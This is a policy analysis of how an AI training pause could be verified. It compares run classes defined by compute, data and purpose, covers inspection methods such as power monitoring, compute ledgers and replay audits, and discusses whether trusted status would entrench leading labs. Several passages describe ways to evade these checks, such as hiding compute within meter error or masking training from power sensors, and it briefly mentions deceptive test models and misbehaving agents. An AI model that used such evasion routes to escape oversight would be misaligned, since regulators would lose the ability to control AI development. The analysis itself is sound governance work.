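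The word "primarily" shows how hard it is to define such a class. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of biological sequences. The run takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the order would have required the developer to report it. If the developer added 2.5 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the run would grow to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, but sequences would make up only 44% of the data. The developer could then argue that it had nothing to report, even though it had trained the model on all the same sequences. A rule based on the absolute amount of biological data would be harder to evade.

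A class defined by training data could also make the rules of a pause more lenient, for example by permitting training on medical images. If hospitals train a model from scratch only on CT scans, it will not learn to write computer viruses, because nothing in the data could teach it to. The limit on data is better evidence of what the model can't do than any FLOP count, and it would remain good evidence if training became ten times more efficient.

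Defining a permitted run by its data only works if the model starts untrained. A general model that the hospitals trained further on CT scans would keep most of what it knew before, and an inspector could not discover this by reading the new dataset. Distillation can also bring in outside knowledge if a general model writes the labels. The definition should therefore cover the starting parameters and the source of the labels as well as the images. Even narrow data is not always safe, as the concern about biological sequences shows.

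Checking a data class takes much more work than checking a FLOP total. One person would need more than 11,000 years to read 2 trillion tokens of text without a break, so inspectors would have to rely on samples and software. If they read 3,000 randomly chosen documents and found nothing forbidden, they could be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the documents were forbidden. If the documents were of similar length, the dataset could still contain up to 2 billion forbidden tokens. Sampling can therefore show that a dataset is mostly medical, but not that it contains no virus genomes. To show that, inspectors would need to search the whole dataset with software that recognized forbidden material, and a determined cheat could disguise the material, for instance by storing text as pictures.

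The data may also be private. The MIRI draft expects some datasets to include health records, trade secrets, banking data or classified information. It requires the developer to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the data, with a log of what they look at and protection against copying. These inspectors can review the data at the training site but may not take any of it away. The hospitals would probably have to remove patients' names before inspectors saw the scans, though a regulator might reasonably accept a check by a medical data authority instead.

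A reinforcement learning run may have no complete dataset to inspect when it begins. The developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts, and the model generates the rest of the data as it learns. Epoch AI describes how the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to generate practice environments, including tools, tasks and scoring rules. An inspector could examine these environments but would find it difficult to predict what a model might learn from a million attempts at the tasks. A class defined by data is therefore best suited to training on a fixed dataset.

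### Classes defined by purpose

The public and politicians are most likely to care about a training run's purpose. Few people would want a treaty against superintelligence to stop a hospital from using AI to detect tumours, and the exceptions in MIRI's draft reflect this. MIRI says the draft's article on research also permits narrow applications, including medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

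Defining permitted training runs by purpose is difficult because a model's abilities depend on its parameters, not on what the developer intends. Suppose a company wants to build an assistant that answers doctors' questions, and trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of general text so that it understands ordinary language. The company may be honest in calling this medical technology, but it will have trained a general-purpose model with about six times the compute limit in the MIRI ban, and the model may also be able to write software. The company could train it to refuse questions outside medicine, but someone who obtained the parameters might be able to remove that training cheaply.

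"Scientific discovery" is an even wider category, because AI research is a science. An honest developer could use it to justify a model that proposed and tested better ways to train models, something the agreement is meant to prevent. A safety evaluation can also require a dangerous model. Researchers who want to know whether their tests detect deception may need to train a model to deceive them. Such a training run could be worthwhile under close supervision, but it would be a bad candidate for standing authorization.

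A regulator could try to judge generality instead of intention. The AI Act defines general-purpose models partly by whether they show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. This avoids relying on the developer's account of what the model is for, but generality can't be tested until there is a model. The MIRI draft partly solves this for runs in its middle band by letting the technical body ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it finds worrying abilities. If the doctors' assistant began to write working code halfway through training, inspectors could stop the run. The technical body can also pause a whole class of runs. Any run class needs such a provision, since a mistake in its definition affects every developer that relies on it.

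A regulator would do better to use purpose to decide which exceptions to write, and then define them in terms that someone can check before training. For tumour detection, it could require that the model be trained from scratch, take only scans as input and produce only an outline and a probability. A chatbot would not meet those conditions even if its developer called it a medical chatbot. After training, the regulator could make the declared purpose a condition of use and penalize a developer that sold the model for something else.

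### Choosing between the definitions

| Basis of the class | Clarity | How well it predicts what the model can do | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High, once the regulator has decided what to count | Fairly well for pre-training with known methods; poorly for reasoning training and for individual tasks | Fast; a factor of nine in two years at the historical rate |
| Data | High for "only CT scans"; low for "primarily biological" | Well for a model trained from scratch on narrow data; poorly if an older model is involved | Slowly for fixed datasets; faster where models generate their own data |
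| Purpose | Low; honest people can disagree about what fits | Poorly without other conditions | The wording can last for decades, but developers may start using general models for the same purpose |

Compute is the best basis for an outer limit, because it applies to every kind of model and a developer can estimate it beforehand. It is less suitable for deciding which runs above the free band should get standing permission. The hospitals' training run for a tumour detector, at 3 × 10²² FLOP, uses five times as much compute as the first language model in the table of examples, which needs no permission, but the detector is almost certainly less worrying. A regulator that looked only at compute would have to inspect the hospitals or raise the free band for everyone.

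It could instead define a class that combined the tests: less than 10²³ FLOP in total, training from scratch, only medical images, labels from human doctors and no text output. The hospitals could start the next day. They would need an individual licence if they later wanted the model to draft its findings in words. This is inconvenient but seems right, since a model that writes text is harder to limit to a narrow task. The FLOP limit would guard against surprises in the data, and the conditions on data and output would still restrict training after better algorithms had made the FLOP limit too generous.

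Such classes would suit specialized models much better than general ones. A chatbot that can discuss anything has no narrow dataset or output to specify, so the regulator could only set a FLOP limit and list approved techniques. Ball and Ramakrishnan's preference for regulating companies is most persuasive for general models. A regulator could still allow very small general models as a class, but it would have to set the FLOP limit low and expect to lower it later.

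## What an inspector can check under each system

Either system is useful only if an inspector can tell whether a particular developer or training run qualifies. An inspector of a trusted developer would spend most of a visit reading meeting minutes, interviewing engineers and watching hired attackers try to break in. An inspector of a permitted run would need the data centre's logs, the training code and data, and the copies of the model saved during training.

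### People and procedures, chips and files

| System | Object of inspection | Measurable facts | Matters of judgement | When a breach usually comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted status | Staff and owners | Shareholdings, job histories, who has access to what | Whether anyone would abuse that access | Before approval, or after something goes wrong |
| Trusted status | Security | Results of break-in tests, access logs | Whether a better attacker would succeed | Before a run if a test exposes the weakness; otherwise after a theft |
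| Trusted status | Management | Time staff take to notice a planted fault | Whether managers would stop a run when stopping is expensive | Mostly after the run |
| Trusted status | Past conduct | Agreement between old reports and raw records | Whether the next run will go the same way | After earlier runs |
| Run class | Chip use | Number of chips, hours, electricity | How fast the chips really worked, and whether a gap in the log matters | During the run with live meters; otherwise afterwards |
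| Run class | Training code | Number of parameters, training method, type of output | Whether a modified technique still counts as an approved one | Before the run, if somebody reads the code in time |
| Run class | Data | Size, format, matches with known collections | Whether the content is narrow enough | Before the run for a fixed dataset; during it if the model generates data |
| Run class | Saved copies of the model | Whether a re-run reproduces them; test scores | What the scores say about danger | During the run and afterwards |

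An inspector can measure many things about a company, but most are only indirect evidence of whether it can be trusted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to staff, governance records, the inner workings of models and information on how the company divides its chips among projects. It defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and depends heavily on what the company says about itself. Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A regulator that granted trusted status today would therefore have to rely partly on the company's honesty, which is what it was trying to establish.

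Company audits can find a weakness before anyone trains anything, but their findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose setting conditions under which it lapses automatically. They would review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, and hold extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release. During a pause, a developer's first run at a much larger scale should also trigger an extra review. Someone also has to carry out these reviews, and GAO found that American agencies had admitted Validated End-Users before agreeing on how to inspect them.

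If a regulator authorizes types of training run, an inspector could in principle read the code and data before training starts. But a developer with standing authorization doesn't wait for a decision on each run, so the inspector may not open the files until the run is half finished. The regulator could recover some of the lost protection by requiring the developer to deposit a hash of each file before starting. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different one, so the developer couldn't later present other code or data as the original.

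### Matching a declared run to a data centre's records

The basic method for checking chip use resembles bookkeeping. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart call it compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, the inspector confirms the entries, and the operator then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. (One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour.)

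The MIRI draft would ordinarily allow a training run of up to 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If each H100 averages about 40% of its peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the limit needs 2.5 billion chip-seconds. That is about 694,000 chip-hours, which 1,000 chips would supply in 29 days.

Suppose the developer declares this run at a data centre with 2,000 H100s. Over a 30-day month, those chips provide 1.44 million chip-hours. The inspector's invented but plausible ledger might look like this:

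| Entry | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 694,000 | Log of jobs, dates of saved copies |
| Running finished models for customers | 500,000 | Bills, network traffic |
| Repairs and idle time | 180,000 | Maintenance records, electricity meter |
| Unexplained | 66,000 | None |
| Total | 1,440,000 | Number of chips multiplied by hours |

The inspector would first check the total by counting the chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments must give the technical body a register of every large cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The inspector would then compare the operator's log with a record the operator didn't write, such as the electricity company's. A facility with 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so the declared run should have used around 700 megawatt-hours.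 If the electricity company supplied only 400 megawatt-hours to the whole building, the log is wrong.

The 66,000 unexplained chip-hours are less than 5% of the total, but at the same speed they would be enough for 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than nine times the amount at which the MIRI draft requires inspectors' approval. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²² FLOP, the inspector would have to reduce the gap to about 6,900 chip-hours, or 0.5% of the month's total. Badly kept repair records could easily leave a gap of that size, so somebody would have to decide whether it was suspicious.

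The speed of the chips is another source of error. If they averaged 4.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second instead of 4 × 10¹⁴, they would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same hours, which is over the ban's threshold. The inspector could time the declared code on the same chips for an hour and compare the result with an estimate based on the number of parameters and the amount of data.

The same electricity reading is compatible with very different amounts of computation, because the energy an operation takes depends on the format of the numbers, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared work a perfect meter could miss. For A100s, an older Nvidia chip, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because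 a chip's capacity depends on the number format.) That upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, but they also found that an operator could actually hide at least 41%. With the most favourable additional checks, including re-running the declared work at settings the inspector had observed, the upper bound fell to 5.9%.

If that last percentage also held for H100s, 1,000 of them could do about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP of undetected work in 29 days. A meter would expose a developer that lied about most of its computing, but it would not be precise enough for the limits in the MIRI draft.

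Even with a perfect ledger, an inspector could not tell what data a training run used or what it was for. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, training the three hospitals' tumour detector would take about 21,000 chip-hours, as would training a small chatbot with the same number of FLOP. The two electricity bills could also be similar. The ledger also covers only places that an inspector knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the power use of a one-megawatt data centre looks the same from outside as that of a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse.

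### Re-running part of the work

An inspector can check what the chips were doing by repeating part of the training run. The inspector picks two saved copies of the model, loads the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later copy. If they match, apart from small rounding differences, the developer has almost certainly described that part of the run truthfully.

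*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies this to fine-tuning that a customer has bought from another company. The provider seals its records, and the auditor then picks steps to replay. To replay a step, the auditor needs the model's parameters, the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them, the state of the program's random number generator and its position in the dataset.

Re-running a sample of a training run takes much less compute than repeating all of it. If the developer of the 10²⁴ FLOP model saved it at 100 evenly spaced points during training and the inspector repeated five of the intervals, the check would take about 35,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 100 chips could complete in two weeks. Choosing where to put that cluster is difficult. Scher and Thiergart say all sides would have to trust it to keep the developer's secrets, which they call "a tall order".

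A successful re-run also ties the model to a particular dataset, which the inspector can then examine. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a public website that checks a training run as it proceeds. The site compares hashes of the training data with a central collection of known texts and shows where each match came from. This check could confirm that a developer had used a public set of medical images, but it would reveal much less about data that nobody had catalogued.

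An inspector can't measure purpose, but can check in the code whether the tumour detector starts from random parameters and whether it can produce anything besides an outline and a probability. For a general model, the inspector has to test saved copies and decide what the scores mean. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that even if inspectors could prove that a run stayed below a given number of operations, somebody would still have to work out whether such a limit prevents the danger.

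### How much a sample of audits would catch

Few regulators could examine every run this closely, so they would probably audit a sample. Nobody has measured how often such audits succeed, but suppose, for illustration, that inspectors choose a fifth of all runs at random and that an audit of a run that broke the rules finds the breach 80% of the time. They would catch any one breach with a probability of 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. With five such runs, they would miss every breach with a probability of 0.84⁵, or about 42%, and catch at least one with a probability of about 58%. If they audited every run, they would catch a single breach 80% of the time and would almost never miss all five.

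The 58% chance of catching at least one of five breaches is more relevant to trusted status, because a developer caught once can lose permission for every future run. Under a system that permits types of run, the five breaches might come from five firms that each train a single model. Each firm would have an 84% chance of escaping detection, and catching one would reveal little about the other four.

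The figure for five breaches assumes that inspectors are equally likely to catch each breach, whether or not they caught the others. That is optimistic when the same developer commits all five, because an audit that misses a certain kind of breach once will probably miss it again. Suppose audits always expose the breaches of 80% of offending developers and never expose those of the other 20%. The chance of catching one breach is still 16%, but the chance of catching at least one of five falls to 54%. Checking every run would raise the second figure only to 80%, and inspectors would need a different kind of audit to do better.

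The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If 5% of audits of honest runs wrongly reported a breach, auditing all of 200 honest runs would produce ten false accusations, while auditing a fifth of them would produce two. The calculation doesn't account for how late a breach is discovered, either. A month's delay would probably be acceptable for the hospitals' detector but might not be for a general model near the ban's threshold, which is a reason to check every run of such a model while it is in progress.

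### What works now

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to being usable. The methods that rival governments would need most are generally the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show which chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates both these records and coarse electricity monitoring as ready. Counters inside the chip that reliably record its operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

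Physical inspection requires no new chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The MIRI draft also has a crude fallback for any group of chips whose activity the technical body can't verify. The operator must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate sources of evidence. Whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews could begin with fairly little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and whether any of them will talk. The other three are security features inside chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around all three until the technology improves. Their study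 also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. The hospitals would need only 64 chips for less than two weeks, so even if the technology improves, inspectors may need other methods for many runs in a permitted class.

### Telling training from other work

Many data centres would be allowed to run finished models during a pause but not to train new ones, so an inspector there would have to recognize training. One approach is to make large-scale training impractical. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, whereas chips running a finished model can work in small groups that send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though better methods of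 training across slow connections would make it less effective.

Inspectors could also use power sensors to detect large training runs, which alternate about once a second between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed software that detects this cycle in a whole facility's electricity supply. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the software detected at least 96% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because each observation lasted five minutes, that rate would mean nearly three false alarms a day at each site. One of the eight concealment methods tested hid training from the software in up to 73% of observations. Combining a whole day's readings still caught at least 87% of the runs concealed this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small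 experiments, this method also increased the computation needed for training by a factor of roughly two to nearly four.

These results come from simulated data centres. The software detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other machines with a similar rhythm can trigger it. At a site with a declared training run, it would confirm only that training was taking place, not who was doing it or what they were training.

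A sensor closer to the chip can be more specific. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, and recorded the current for more than 23 hours. Software trained only on permitted work flagged anything that looked different. It caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 bursts of training interspersed with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

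It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency held, 1,000 chips with their own sensors would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The method also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm sounded almost continuously whenever the chip was idle, which any inspector would notice. Other faults made the software miss training silently. Inspectors can catch some of these by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found that this test misses others.

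### Protecting trade secrets

The evidence that best shows whether a training run was legal is also what a competitor would most like to steal. An inspector who can re-run part of the training has the code, some of the data and at least two copies of the model. The MIRI draft requires supervised access. A regulator could also adopt Brundage and colleagues' proposal to let only a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies already work in similar ways. These precautions limit copying, but inspectors can still remember useful ideas they have seen.

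Technical methods might reduce how much the inspector has to see. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that would hash and timestamp all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. An inspector would not need to keep a readable copy of the traffic, and could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matched the hashes. This could reveal undeclared work but would not show whether the declared work was legal.

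In theory, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, could let an inspector check more. A developer might use one to prove that it trained a model on a particular dataset without showing anyone the data or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that such proofs are substantially harder for training than for running a finished model, because training takes far more computation and each step depends on the ones before it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of companies or states. Such tools are still mainly a hope for large training runs, so a pause that began soon would have to rely on supervised visits.

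Under a trusted-developer system, an inspector may not need to see the training data. But a full report on a developer's security would itself be sensitive, because it would list weak points that a thief might find more useful than the code.

### Whether one country would accept another's certificate

Suppose the United States certifies OpenAI as a trusted developer and asks China to accept the certificate. Customs services accept each other's vetting of traders, though not consistently, and they can still open a suspicious container. To judge the certificate for itself, China would want the results of break-in tests, the list of people with access to the models and the record of past incidents. The American government would be reluctant to give a rival's officials information that could help them steal from the company. China would therefore have to take the certificate largely on trust,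 and the United States would have the same problem if China certified DeepSeek.

Certificates for individual runs should be easier for another country to accept, because both countries could check the same facts. They could count the chips together, seal the same meters and agree on which stretches of training to repeat. Each would still need to trust the equipment. China could hardly be expected to rely on a counter that an American company had designed and only Americans had examined. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a serious problem for features built into chips, and propose that both sides vet any device that records traffic.

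*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods with what AI would require. The agency checks that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear technology to military uses. It has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to Scher and colleagues, so other governments don't have to rely on the host country's word alone. Cameras and seals would suit a room full of chips, but they wouldn't show whether a company's managers listen to warnings.

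The MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve on site any run that needs a licence, so neither country has to rely much on the other's inspectors. Standing authorization would remove this double check unless the two countries agreed on each class of run together and each audited a sample of runs in the other. A third country without its own inspectors would have to rely on the American and Chinese ones. Approval by both could give it some reassurance, because the two countries are rivals and neither would have much reason to do the other a favour.

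Even joint inspection depends on each government's behaviour at home. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) gives the example of China telling its citizens to hand in their chips. The United States would want to know whether they had done so. Scher thinks foreign inspectors might observe how a country enforces its own law, but expects this to be hard. The agreement does provide for challenge inspections, in which one country asks to look at a suspicious site in another. According to MIRI, a council that initially consists of the United States and China must approve these by consensus. Read literally, that rule would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, although a refusal would be informative.

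A government could also deal with foreign developers directly instead of accepting foreign certificates. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes that developers of frontier models register them confidentially with the state, disclosing the compute, data sources, safety tests and known risks. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so foreign developers would have to register to sell to them. A pause authority could demand the same disclosures about a foreign company's training, and keep the model off the market if the company refused. This would give the authority some influence over companies that want to sell abroad, but little over a laboratory that trains models only for its own government.

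## Whether trusted status would entrench the leading labs

A regulator that decides which developers may train AI also decides which companies may compete. The companies with the strongest security and the longest records are mostly those that already lead the market, so even honest vetting could protect them from rivals, an effect called entrenchment. People argued about this well before anyone drafted a detailed pause agreement, and much of that argument took place in 2023, over whether the United States should license AI development.

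### The licensing dispute of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked him which rules he would make, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities. He told the senators that the rules shouldn't slow down small companies or open-source projects, which publish a model's parameters for anyone to download and modify. He didn't tell Kennedy whether an "effort" meant a company, a model or a single project.

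In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They wanted safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that governments could see what companies were building, and ways to make developers comply. The strictest option they considered was requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps also to develop one. Whether the rules applied would depend on the danger a model might pose to public safety, whoever built it.

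Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley came closer to proposing trusted status that September, in their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. A company would need a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, it would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. An independent body would audit applicants. The senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, evidently because they expected the industry to try to influence it.

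Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to train AI models, answered Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that controls on development would leave a few companies and governments with full access to the most powerful models, while everyone else got restricted products. He wanted the law to regulate how people use AI, not how they develop it. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture (getting a regulator to serve the industry it oversees). Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and were spreading fear of human extinction. He thought burdensome licensing would crush innovation.

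LeCun also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023). It warned that hurried regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power, and argued that open models let outsiders check the technology and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Meta had a commercial interest in this argument, since it gave away the parameters of its Llama models. OpenAI had the opposite interest, since it sold access to models it kept private.

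Altman and his critics both said they wanted to spare small and open developers, so much of the disagreement was about where the licensing threshold would be set and whether it would stay there. But a high threshold wouldn't help an open-source developer that crossed it. Developers who publish a model's parameters can't comply with a licence that requires them to keep the parameters secret or monitor the model after release. During a pause, trusted status would almost certainly include a duty to guard the parameters. This would deliberately exclude open developers, because governments can't recall a model that people have downloaded, which is also the reason MIRI gives for its strict limit on post-training. Critics can dispute that reason, but better drafting is unlikely to prevent the exclusion.

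Entrenchment can also be unintended. Compliance may cost too much for small firms, newcomers may lack the record the regulator wants, incumbents may shape the criteria, and the pause may preserve the existing ranking of companies.

### Compliance costs that don't shrink with the firm

Nobody knows what it would cost an AI developer to apply for trusted status, but suppose it costs $1 million in staff time, security work and outside tests. That would be a negligible expense for a company that spends $1 billion a year on research. MIRI estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the three hospitals' run of 3 × 10²² FLOP would cost around $30,000. Applying for trusted status would cost them about 33 times as much as the training.

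The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied recent case of a rule with heavy fixed costs. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, that more than 27,000 leading websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers than smaller ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share.

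Most of this had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store and found a more lasting change. About a third of the apps left the store after the law took effect, and new apps appeared at half the previous rate.

The websites' behaviour suggests that fixed costs are only part of the problem. Website owners who worried about their own liability had a reason to choose suppliers they had heard of, whatever those suppliers spent on compliance. Hospitals and banks might also prefer to buy from AI developers with trusted status, even where the law allowed them to buy from others. The status would then work as an advertisement, which the regulator would have some trouble preventing.

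The GDPR is a coverage rule, though, and doesn't require a company to get permission before it opens. American drug regulation is closer to a permission rule, because since 1962 a company has had to show that a new drug works before selling it. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that the stricter regime badly damaged the research productivity of small American drug companies. Large ones lost a little productivity but more than made up for it in sales, because they had fewer competitors.

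That is strong evidence that a permission rule can entrench firms, but the rule requires separate approval for each drug. The evidence therefore counts against individual licences for training runs at least as much as against trusted status. A small developer refused trusted status during a pause would have to get an individual licence, and pay for a review, every time it trained.

Run classes would entrench the leading labs much less than trusted status would. The hospitals would still have to read the definition, keep logs and deposit hashes of their files, which might take an engineer a week. Their costs would rise if the definition changed often or was so vague that they needed a lawyer to interpret it.

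Several mild rules can also add up to a heavy burden. A post on *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, cites audit mandates proposed in New York, reporting duties in Colorado and a new oversight body once considered in Vermont. Each might look harmless alone, but the post argues that together they can severely slow AI development, with small start-ups among the worst affected. A pause authority's paperwork would add to that burden.

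### A record that newcomers can't have

A new company can buy good security but would still lack a five-year record of accurate reports. The US government admitted the first Validated End-Users without visiting them because officials already knew them from past licences. A pause authority would be tempted to do the same with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Suppose trusted status required ten audited runs and no serious violation. The leading companies might meet that requirement on the first day of the pause by submitting logs from earlier runs. A newcomer that needed a separate licence for each run, and waited two months for each, would spend 20 months waiting for decisions. If it lost customers or staff in the meantime, it might never reach the tenth run.

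A rule that gave trusted status only to developers with a track record could have excluded Anthropic when former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, because the company had no record yet. A regulator could count founders' earlier work, which would have let Anthropic in. But that would mainly help people who had already worked at a leading lab, and would still exclude a group of university researchers with an unusual idea.

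The incumbents' records include failures, however. A regulator that took OpenAI's 19 published cases of misbehaving agents seriously might conclude that a company with no history was the better risk. But officials will probably find it easier to approve a company with a long record, a familiar compliance team and a promise to do better than one with no record, especially if refusal would halt an incumbent that thousands of businesses rely on.

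Authorizing permitted types of training run avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't consider who the developer is. The problem would return if the definition of a permitted type included a condition such as "by an experienced operator".

### Who writes the criteria

Officials will ask AI companies what good security looks like, and even companies that answer honestly may describe what they already do. If a leading lab keeps its models on a separate cluster of computers, officials could make that a condition of approval, even though a small developer might achieve the same security by keeping its only model on one machine without an internet connection.

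Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* about how industry influences US AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy and ten influence over academic research. But the experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. LeCun and Ng feared almost the opposite, a regime so strict that only the leading labs could satisfy it. Interviews can't show which outcome is more common, and an industry might well want weak duties for itself and strict conditions for newcomers.

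Permitting types of training run also carries the risk that companies will influence the criteria, and outsiders may find that influence harder to follow. The companies that know the most about training could give the most help to the officials who maintain the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques, and would gain the most if the list included their own methods. They would also benefit if the rules for counting compute left out the compute used to train older models that new ones learn from.

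A class definition is public, so rivals can point to the clause if it seems written to favor one company. They would have much more trouble showing that officials had judged one company's security report too leniently, because the report would be secret.

### A ranking that stops moving

A pause would also protect the leaders directly, by stopping others from catching up. Under the MIRI draft, companies that owned the largest existing models could sell access to them throughout the pause, but new companies ordinarily could not train models as large.

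Without a pause, leads in AI are short. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's view that the American labs are usually only a few months apart and that China is seldom more than a year behind them. If a company with a four-month lead stopped for two years along with everyone else, customers would have two years and four months to sign contracts with it and build their systems around its model.

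Something similar happened in American television when the Federal Communications Commission stopped granting licences for new stations in September 1948 while it worked out how to prevent interference. It expected the freeze to last months, but didn't lift it until April 1952. In the meantime, just over a hundred stations that were already on the air or authorized faced no new competitors. Many cities had only one or two stations, most of which preferred programmes from NBC or CBS, the two strongest networks. A rival network, DuMont, struggled to find stations that would carry its programmes and closed a few years after the freeze ended. DuMont had other problems too, so the freeze doesn't fully explain its closure.

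How much a pause would preserve the labs' current ranking depends on where governments set the limit. If they set it at the level the leaders have already reached, the followers can keep training until they reach it too, which narrows the gap. If they set it far below that level, as MIRI would for safety, the followers can't catch up. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses delaying AI systems above a specified level of capability, which leaves followers more room to catch up than a low limit on compute. It adds that a slowdown in the US alone would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on.

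Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes between halting AI progress and choosing how fast it goes, which people now call pacing. He thinks a halt would likely be a blunder because work would later resume from a worse position. For competition, the main difference is how long the restriction lasts. A faster follower can still overtake a leader that must slow down for a few months, but not one protected by a ban on large runs.

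A pause would freeze the leading labs' advantage whether it authorized training by developer or by type of run. Trusted status would make this worse if approved developers could train above the limit that applied to everyone else, because they would start with the best models and be the only companies allowed to improve them.

### Amodei's proposals in 2026

Amodei has proposed stronger regulation three times in 2026, and has drawn the accusation of regulatory capture that LeCun made in 2023. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, and compared this system to the one for aircraft. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. The paper also called for protection against political favouritism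 and arbitrary decisions.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to accept evaluators with employee-like access, and on democratic governments and industry to agree on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei hoped for coordination with China as a third step. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He opposes a general pause, so neither he nor his critics were arguing about who should be allowed to train during one.

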